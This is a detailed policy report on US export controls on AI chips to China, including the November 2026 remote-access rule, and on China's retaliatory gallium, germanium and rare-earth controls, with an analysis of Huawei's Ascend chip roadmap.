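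Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a lower TPP also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A second band, with lighter restrictions, covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

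| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold | Compared with the 21,000 ceiling of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | About half | Below |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | Below |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | Below |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times | Above |

The H20 falls just outside every band. It is 32 points short of 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. Nvidia plainly designed it for Chinese customers around the rule.

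TPP also doesn't account for memory speed or size. When a finished model answers a user, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100, so it is much better at serving users than its TPP suggests. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its memory is larger and faster.

### Four years of rules

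*BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (Mondaq, 2022) described the October 2022 rules as "calibrated" to leave older generations of chips alone, and warned that their long-term effect would depend on whether allies with chip industries adopted similar rules. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed of its best chips but had slower interconnects.

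In October 2023 the bureau replaced the interconnect test with a performance density test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported, because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries. The additions included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, which soon became leading importers of American AI chips.

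The Biden administration tried to stop this displacement with the diffusion rule of January 2025, which applied controls worldwide. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit, while arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which it could raise by making security commitments to the US government. The rule also restricted the export of closed models' parameters.

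The AI Diffusion Rule never came into full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Older licence requirements for companies with a Chinese parent remained in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but officials seem to have left unclear whether these applied outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce them against Chinese companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

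US policy on the H20 changed faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The next loosening covered a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,919, is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is far above it.

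A company that wants such a licence must show that its Chinese sales won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to American customers, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The bureau kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, apparently preferring to license a known buyer in China over an operator in a third country.

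### Smuggling and the gaps in tool controls

Chip smuggling, which officials call diversion, usually starts with a lawful sale. A company in a country with looser rules orders servers and names itself as the user. It then ships them to China or sells them to someone who does. The manufacturer may see nothing unusual, and after delivery it has little reason to check that the servers are still there.

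Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows how hard it can be to tell a chip smuggler from a legitimate customer. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and ran data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024, and it denies sending chips to China. But it does provide Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). An inspection in Malaysia could confirm that every server was still there without revealing whether a Chinese laboratory was using them.

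American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. The trackers can reveal a diverted server, but they don't help when a Chinese company orders chips directly from a foreign factory. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, although Huawei had been cut off from TSMC for years. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced a rule to stop such orders. Foundries must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless the designer has approved status or someone reliable vouches for the chip's properties.

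The tool controls have different weaknesses. Because the original policy spared older chip generations, Chinese factories can still buy a lot of foreign equipment, and much of it works for more than one generation. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slow and wastes more chips but doesn't require the newest machines, which SMIC can't buy. The December 2024 rules also contain exceptions for some companies from allied countries, so the controls depend partly on what those countries' governments license. While the affiliates rule is suspended, a listed chipmaker's subsidiary isn't automatically subject to the parent's restrictions.

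Nobody has measured these gaps the way analysts have tried to measure smuggled and rented chips. They may matter more in the long run, because a production tool can make new processors for years.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting let Chinese companies use advanced chips without possessing them. A Chinese laboratory would sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet and get a trained model back. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 the bureau added that training models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible military use. That made some contracts risky but did not forbid renting in general.

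Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented abroad and 7% would be smuggled. These figures are hard to check, because The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* both cite the forecast without explaining how the Institute produced it or what counts as advanced compute. The smuggling figure is probably less certain, since successful smugglers leave few records, whereas data centres announce contracts and order large amounts of power. But the rental figure is nearly five times as large, so rental would probably be the bigger leak even if the smuggling figure were well off.

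### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, it aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It also formally rescinded the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the government stopped enforcing it.

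Anyone shipping advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre outside the United States will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit covers all customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries combined, and data centres that share work are counted together. The National Law Review calculates that the limit equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. The diffusion rule had let a single customer buy more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

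A second test has no minimum size. The bureau holds that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing capacity. The two tests catch different cases. In a data centre with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer renting 600 uses only 9.5 million TPP but fails the second test because it has 60% of the capacity. In a data centre with 10,000, a Chinese customer renting 1,000 has a tenth of the capacity but takes the operator over the first test's limit of 12 million TPP. A customer renting 400 chips in the smaller centre would pass both tests.

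Even 758 H100s are useful. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a cluster just below the new limit could in principle train V3 in about five months. A frontier model of late 2026 needs far more computing power. A Chinese company could also rent small amounts of it from many unconnected data centres, which would be of little use for one large training run but would work well for answering users' questions.

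Suppliers must now obtain a data centre's customer-screening records, including who owns or controls the companies that rent from it. If the operator refuses, the bureau presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The restrictions still apply after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that bought chips for local customers needs authorisation if it later turns them over to Chinese customers above the limit. The restrictions also cover intermediaries, so a Singaporean firm can't rent the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing.

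To curb smuggling, the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is American. Exporters using that exception must file monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP and names of the parties. The United Arab Emirates is subject to a separate requirement with an exception for preapproved parties, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The bureau may add countries, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau is considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat a Chinese-designed chip as unrestricted.

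The rule exempts chips rented to Chinese companies for systems that only recommend products or content, if the supplier files a report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that this exemption excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Chinese companies can also keep renting from data centres in the United States, since chips there have not left the country. If they moved half of their forecast overseas compute to American facilities, the rule would reduce their expected total compute by about a sixth rather than a third. Washington could then cut them off quickly, but American facilities may lack the spare capacity, and providers may not want the political trouble.

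The legal basis is uncertain. The bureau argues that the 2023 rule covered chips exported “for an entity” based in China, including a chip sent to Malaysia mainly for a Chinese renter. It has asked companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. The bureau's reading is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on computing services and its support for the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be necessary if the power already existed. The new test for shipments looks easier to defend, because it applies when a seller ships hardware knowing how it will be used. An operator abroad that already owns its chips has a better argument that renting them out is not an export.

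Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Foreign customers may start to prefer suppliers that don't demand their client lists, although few alternatives are as good today. Chinese AI companies tried to reserve overseas capacity before the rule came out. When it did, shares in the model developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%, presumably because investors expected Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

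### How leaks and loosenings move the reference states

Before November 2026, the partial split was less complete than it appeared from the export rules. Chinese companies couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them by the hour in Malaysia. For a laboratory training a model, this was fairly close to managed interdependence. Strict enforcement of the rental rule would make the partial split real for chips, and stopping smuggling and closing the foundry route would reinforce it. None of these steps would create a full split, because Chinese companies could still lawfully rent chips in the United States, and open-weight models and minerals would still move between the two countries.

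Closing the gaps in controls on chipmaking tools would go further. China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment from foreign firms, so an effective ban that included tools for older chips would end one of the largest legal technology trades left between the two sides. It would also need the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose a major market.

Licensing H200s works in the opposite direction. If sales grew large, Chinese laboratories would have less reason to rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, and the partial split would shift towards managed interdependence, with only the newest chips out of reach. Dropping the rental rule would have a similar effect while leaving the chips outside China.

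Washington can withdraw rented access to chips more easily than it can reverse sales. Revoking a licence stops future shipments, but the H200s already delivered keep running in China for years. The government can end rented access when a contract comes up for renewal, or sooner if the operator cooperates. This is an argument for allowing rental rather than sales, at least under American operators. Supporters of the November rule can reply that a model trained on rented chips stays in Chinese hands after the contract ends.

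The rule stands for now. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive and returned on 23 November after Trump lobbied for him. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The public can comment until 18 January 2027, and the bureau can revise the rule afterwards because it is an interim rule. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Operators that miss the deadline risk losing future chip supplies, and the bureau's treatment of them will show how strictly it means to enforce the rule.

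## China's mineral controls and the cycle of retaliation

The Chinese government has answered the US chip controls by restricting exports of metals. It can't retaliate by withholding chips, because American laboratories don't depend on Chinese processors. Since August 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required export licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and several rare earths. It has tightened and relaxed the strictest of these rules as relations with Washington changed.

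### Why these metals are chokepoints

Gallium is the clearest case. Chipmakers combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that switch faster than silicon or withstand higher voltages, which suits them to radio amplifiers, lasers and power converters. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) yearly summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). It produced about 900 tonnes in 2025, while Japan and Russia together produced nine. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987 and uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, mostly in integrated circuits.

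Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful, and the world's supply contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. But producers can recover gallium economically only as a by-product, usually from the liquor left when a refinery turns bauxite into alumina. Refineries won't process more bauxite just to get gallium, so a higher price adds little supply until someone installs more recovery equipment. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar et al., 2024) notes that germanium supply is limited in the same way, since it comes from zinc-smelter residues and coal ash.

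Germanium is used in infrared lenses and in the cores of optical fibres, where it raises the refractive index and so keeps the light inside. Estimates of China's share of world supply range from 60% (*China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*, Mining.com) to 79% (Rhodium Group). The United States has more alternatives to Chinese germanium than to Chinese gallium. Belgium supplied 41% of American germanium imports and China 23%, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026). Antimony goes mainly into flame retardants, batteries and ammunition. China supplied 55% of American imports of antimony metal and oxide, according to USGS's *Antimony* (2026).

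Rare earths are 17 metals that tend to occur together and are hard to separate, so refining matters more than mining. Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026) reports that the United States mined about 51,000 tonnes (measured as oxide) in 2025, but this ore contains little of the heavier elements that magnet makers find hardest to replace. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production, without giving a source.

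Neodymium magnets move the heads in hard disks and turn the motors in fans and chipmaking machines. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working when they get hot. Chip factories also use rare earths in sputtering targets, which are slabs of metal from which ions knock off atoms to coat a wafer. Yttrium protects the blades of gas turbines, so a shortage can delay the power plants that data centres need.

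How long a replacement takes depends on which step is missing. A new rare-earth mine takes about eight years. Adding a product to an existing refinery is quicker, though the Australian company Lynas doesn't expect to make yttrium at its Malaysian plant until 2028. Gallium plants in countries such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan have roughly 100 tonnes of idle capacity, about five times what American industry uses directly, but Nassar and colleagues doubt that all of it could restart at once. Chipmakers would then have to test the new material, which might take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's latest round of rare-earth export controls* (2025).

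### From licences to a ban

The August 2023 licensing rules for gallium and germanium required a committed end user for each export. They didn't ban sales to anyone, but the requirement made it hard for traders abroad to rebuild their stocks. The Chinese price of primary gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). In November 2024, USGS (2024) warned that China could use licensing to tighten restrictions progressively.

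On 3 December 2024, just after Washington extended its controls on chipmaking tools and memory, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued Announcement 46, which 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints. The first clause bans exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, officials must in principle refuse exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and must examine graphite sales more strictly. Anyone in a third country who passes the Chinese materials on to an American buyer is also liable.

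American imports of gallium metal rose despite the ban, from 11 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 25 tonnes in 2025, by Schnebele's figures. The ban lasted until November, so some of the metal may have arrived after it ended, and some may have been Chinese gallium shipped through other countries. Buyers paid more for gallium, about $580 a kilogram on average, up from $439 the year before. The price of antimony more than doubled, to $25 a pound.

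The fall in trade is clearer for germanium. China's exports of the metal fell 55% in 2025 while Chinese producers' stocks roughly doubled, according to Asian Metal's *Germanium Industry Annual Report 2025*. Lifting a restriction evidently doesn't restore trade at once. China had suspended the ban by December 2025, but its exports of wrought germanium that month were still 69% lower than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026).

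In April 2025 China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, in response to Donald Trump's tariffs. The licences apply to buyers in every country. Liu reported for CNN in *China tightens rare earth export curbs* that they quickly disrupted industries from cars to defence. Shortages eased only slowly after the two governments reached a deal in June.

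The effect on yttrium has been severe. UA.News' *中国延长暂停稀土出口限制措施期限*, citing Bloomberg and the price agency Argus Media, puts China's yttrium oxide exports at about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. Japan received 4 tonnes in September 2026, down from 51 tonnes a year earlier. A tonne of yttrium cost about $1.15 million in Europe, roughly 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144. Before the controls, the two prices were nearly the same.

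Figures for rare earths as a whole can mislead. Johnston reports that American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals rose 169% by weight in 2025 while their total value fell slightly, so the imported materials were much cheaper on average. An unnamed think tank cited in *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, claims that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell 75% in the year after the truce. That figure can't be compared with Johnston's without knowing which products the think tank counted.

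### The rules of 9 October 2025

In autumn 2025, Washington's affiliates rule extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. About ten days later, MOFCOM announced its widest controls so far. They added five rare earths to the licensing list, along with rare-earth processing equipment, synthetic diamond and some battery and graphite products. Announcement 62 restricted the export of rare-earth technology and barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare-earth producers without permission.

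Announcement 61 went furthest because it covered sales between two foreign companies. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, or sputtering targets if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value.

A German company shipping a $10,000 motor assembly to California needs a licence from Beijing if the magnets contain $12 worth of Chinese dysprosium, because the threshold is 0.1% of the price, or $10. Neodymium isn't on the list of metals, so even $200 worth would not count towards the threshold. If the company builds the motor into a machine worth $1 million, the same $12 of dysprosium is 0.0012% of the machine's value, below the threshold. By comparison, the usual American minimum-content test would allow $2,500 of US parts in a $10,000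 product.

The rule would cover magnets, parts containing magnets and sputtering targets, but not bare processors, so Tom's Hardware overstated its reach by describing it as applying to any product with enough Chinese rare-earth material in it. The rule would affect AI chips through the factories that make them. MOFCOM would in principle refuse sales to foreign militaries. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer, memory with 256 or more layers, and the tools and materials for either. It would also decide case by case on exports for AI research with potential military uses. Since all leading AI processors are finer than 14 nanometres, Chinese officials would have a say over supplies to every factory that makes them.

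A second test depends on technology instead of value. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, it covers listed items made with controlled Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the metal came from somewhere else. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* compares the policy with the American foreign direct product rule, which it closely resembles. China also copied the American affiliates rule. MOFCOM defended the notice as common international practice in a statement carried by SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025).

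No one knows whether the 0.1% test would work. Each supplier would have to tell the next one how much controlled metal a part contains, and many probably don't know. The test was due to start on 1 December 2025, but MOFCOM suspended it before then.

### What a complete cut-off would cost

Nassar and colleagues modelled the effect on the American economy if China stopped its net exports of gallium and germanium. They started with tables of what 405 American industry groups buy from one another. They then estimated how much metal would remain available after allowing for stocks, spare capacity outside China and the response of buyers and sellers to higher prices. Finally, they looked for the pattern of production that used no more than this amount and differed least from the old one, measured by the sum of squared changes in trade between industries, sales to final users and value added.

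This model limits the direct damage to the share of an industry's output that contains the metal. Earlier models treated all of the output as if it did, even though most chips contain no gallium.

Losing gallium would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion). Losing germanium would reduce it by $0.4 billion, and losing both would reduce it by $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). Semiconductor Today reports that semiconductor device makers would bear over 40% of the loss and that gallium prices could rise by more than 150%. The total is tiny relative to the whole economy, but the gallium loss is about 200 times the $15 million Americans spent on imported gallium metal in 2025.

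China's actual ban was much milder than the modelled one. It applied only to the United States, which still imported gallium, though the average import price rose about 30%. The $3.4 billion figure therefore probably overstates the damage from a ban on American buyers alone. It may understate the damage from a worldwide ban today, because the industry data are from 2021, before the AI building boom increased demand for fibre and lasers.

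### Why leverage shrinks with use

When one government restricts something the other country needs, the target looks for something to restrict in return. The target's losses begin when its stocks run out and continue until it finds a substitute or negotiates an end to the restriction. The first government's leverage depends on the losses it can still cause, and therefore on how long the target would have to go without what was restricted.

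Suppose a buyer has six months of stock and needs 24 months to build a refinery. A surprise embargo leaves it short for 18 months. If the seller instead threatens an embargo first and the buyer starts building at once, an embargo a year later leaves it short for six months. If the buyer has also doubled its stock by then, it has no shortage. A threat that the buyer believes can therefore use up the seller's leverage almost as fast as an embargo does.

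The controls also hurt Chinese producers. Germanium producers in China had unsold metal in 2025, and Chinese rare-earth prices fell in the months after the April 2025 controls, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. High prices abroad also make it more profitable to open rival plants.

Stockpiling enough gallium for five years of direct American consumption would cost only about $55 million at the 2025 import price. Yet the Pentagon held germanium and no gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by the United Nations University. China's licensing rules make it hard to build a gallium stockpile, because the licences require a committed end use and stockpiling does not count as one.

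The Chinese government has other ways to slow the search for substitutes. The October 2025 controls on processing equipment and technology would make foreign refineries harder to build, much as the American tool controls make Chinese chip factories harder to build. In June 2026, MOFCOM (2026) revised how it handles reports of breaches of its mineral controls, which could help it find re-exports to the United States. New Chinese decrees also worry companies that want to move factories out of China. The US government says Chinese rules could penalise them for doing so, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026). Decree 835 lets Chinese authorities act against those who help enforce foreign measures that Beijing considers improper, which could include suppliers that obey American export controls.

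China could also regain leverage by selling gallium freely again and undercutting new producers, a risk that investors in a new plant have to consider. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped primary gallium production between 2013 and 2016, and China has nearly twice the capacity it uses. Government support could reduce the risk to investors, but American funding has been modest so far. In late 2025, the Energy Department announced up to $6 million for gallium research and development, and the War Department gave $29.9 million to a company developing a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

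### Busan and Shenzhen as tests

The events of October 2025 fit this mechanism well. After the Chinese rules of 9 October, Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software. Each side threatened the other with losses it couldn't quickly avoid, and neither had yet suffered the full harm that its own measures would do to itself. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules and the second clause of Announcement 46, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. Both kept their older controls, including China's April rare-earth licences and the main American limits on chips.

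But the two leaders had been expected to meet anyway, so both governments may have introduced measures partly to have something to give up. If so, the outcome in Busan is weaker evidence of which side had more leverage.

The truce did not stop retaliation in other goods. In 2026 American agencies restricted foreign communications equipment and robots and banned imports from another 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. China responded on 5 August with stricter controls on drone parts exported to the United States, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and sanctions on American organisations. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) counts six sanctioned organisations, while *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, counts seven. China's measures matched the American ones fairly closely and did not cover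 minerals.

In November 2026, just after China extended its suspension of rare-earth controls, Washington restricted the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If China retaliated automatically, it would have restored the gallium ban by letting that suspension lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension instead.

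Washington presented the rule as closing loopholes, and Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics told The Business Times that the consequences could depend on whether Beijing accepted the distinction. Beijing did not accept it. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reported that on 1 December MOFCOM listed the rule among American efforts to suppress Chinese AI, along with more than 20 measures by the communications regulator since Busan. Beijing more plausibly held back its minerals because it thought them more useful as a threat, particularly with tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods agreed and another summit due in Miami in mid-December.

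The shorter extensions support this reading. In 2025 China suspended the measures for about a year, and in 2026 for only two months at a time. Two-month suspensions give the Chinese government frequent chances to reconsider, but companies can't plan a year's purchases around them. The drawback for China is that buyers have a constant reason to look for other suppliers. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that China's controls let companies anticipate supply-chain adjustments, which he considered stabilising, but those adjustments can also lead customers to stop buying from China.

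Tensions have risen again since the Shenzhen summit. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could double if Washington finds China uncooperative, according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back* (2026). On 30 November China imposed worldwide export controls on some advanced robots and their components. Hours later American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The robot controls may be a delayed response to American restrictions, though Beijing cited national security. The suspensions of the mineral controls remained in place.

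### Which controls apply in December 2026

China's suspension of the second clause of Announcement 46, which covers gallium, originally ran to 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). MOFCOM's notice, published in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), continues the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* had given November 2027, probably because it got the year of the earlier deadline wrong. MOFCOM also extended the suspension of the October 2025 rules from 11 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026).

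| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | April 2025 | In force |
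| Licences for five more rare earths, plus processing equipment and technology | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| The 0.1% rule for foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

With China's gallium ban suspended, suppliers still need a licence to sell to American buyers, but officials now review applications under the ordinary rules instead of refusing them in principle. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, made the same point in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Washington relaxed its control on Nvidia's H200 in the same way.

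The rare-earth suspension ends on the same day as the wider trade truce. If the two governments fail to renew either, the 0.1% rule could apply immediately, since its original start date has long passed. The gallium ban would stay suspended for another 17 days unless China restored it sooner.

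## How chips, software and models separate into two supply chains

China can restore or lift a ban on gallium in a day, but chips and software take years to separate. Companies have to design processors, equip factories and rewrite programs before they can do without the other side's products, and once they have paid for that work, they have less reason to go back. By December 2026 the split had gone furthest in hardware, while AI models from each country were still used in the other.

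### Chips made without extreme ultraviolet light

Huawei designs the most widely used Chinese AI processors, the Ascend series. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits using light with about one-fourteenth the wavelength of the light in SMIC's older machines. SMIC can make up only part of the difference by exposing each layer several times. A 2026 Epoch AI comparison of Huawei and Nvidia puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

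Large chips are also harder for SMIC to make. Defects land on a wafer roughly at random, so the chance that a die (one piece of silicon) has none falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's illustration, 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would. This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies, from two of about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C of 2025 to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. At the illustrative defect rate, about 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working dies from each.

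The smaller dies make a weaker chip. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei's rotating chairman gave the Ascend 950's speed as 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is a total processing performance of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 and less than that of the 910C. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of the 950 between the H100 and the H200. That ranking makes sense only if it counts 4-bit operations, of which the 950 performs 2,000 trillion a second. The H100 performs about as many 8-bit operations. Many finished models run well on 4-bit numbers, but training usually needs longer ones.

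Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and processing users' prompts, and the 950DT is for training and generating answers. Huawei plans to double computing speed with each later generation.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Date announced in 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | Early 2026 | On sale, in limited supply |
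| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | Late 2026 | Training systems in testing |
| Ascend 960 | 2,000 | Late 2027 | Brought forward to early 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 4,000 | Late 2028 | 2028 |

City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) gives the new date for the 960. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei must get most of the fourfold gain from larger dies or more dies per package. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei succeeds, the 970 will be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

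Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. It began with a phone processor in 2026, which made sense because small, cool dies are far easier to stack. Both dies in a stack must work, and at the defect rate above, they do in about half of all pairs of phone dies and 1% of pairs of large AI dies. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend before 2030, two years after Nvidia should have its own stacked chips, made on a much finer process.

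Until then Huawei relies on connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them in 160 cabinets, and software can treat them as one computer. Xu claimed 6.7 times the computing power of the rack Nvidia planned for late 2026. That rack holds 72 processors, so by Xu's figures each Ascend chip has about a seventeenth of the computing power of an Nvidia processor. Seven Nvidia racks would exceed the SuperPoD's total.

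The network connecting the chips also affects speed. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't offer that across thousands of chips, so data for a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested. Models built from many small specialist sub-models, known as experts, should slow down less, because the chips running them mostly exchange very short messages. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much other work slows down.

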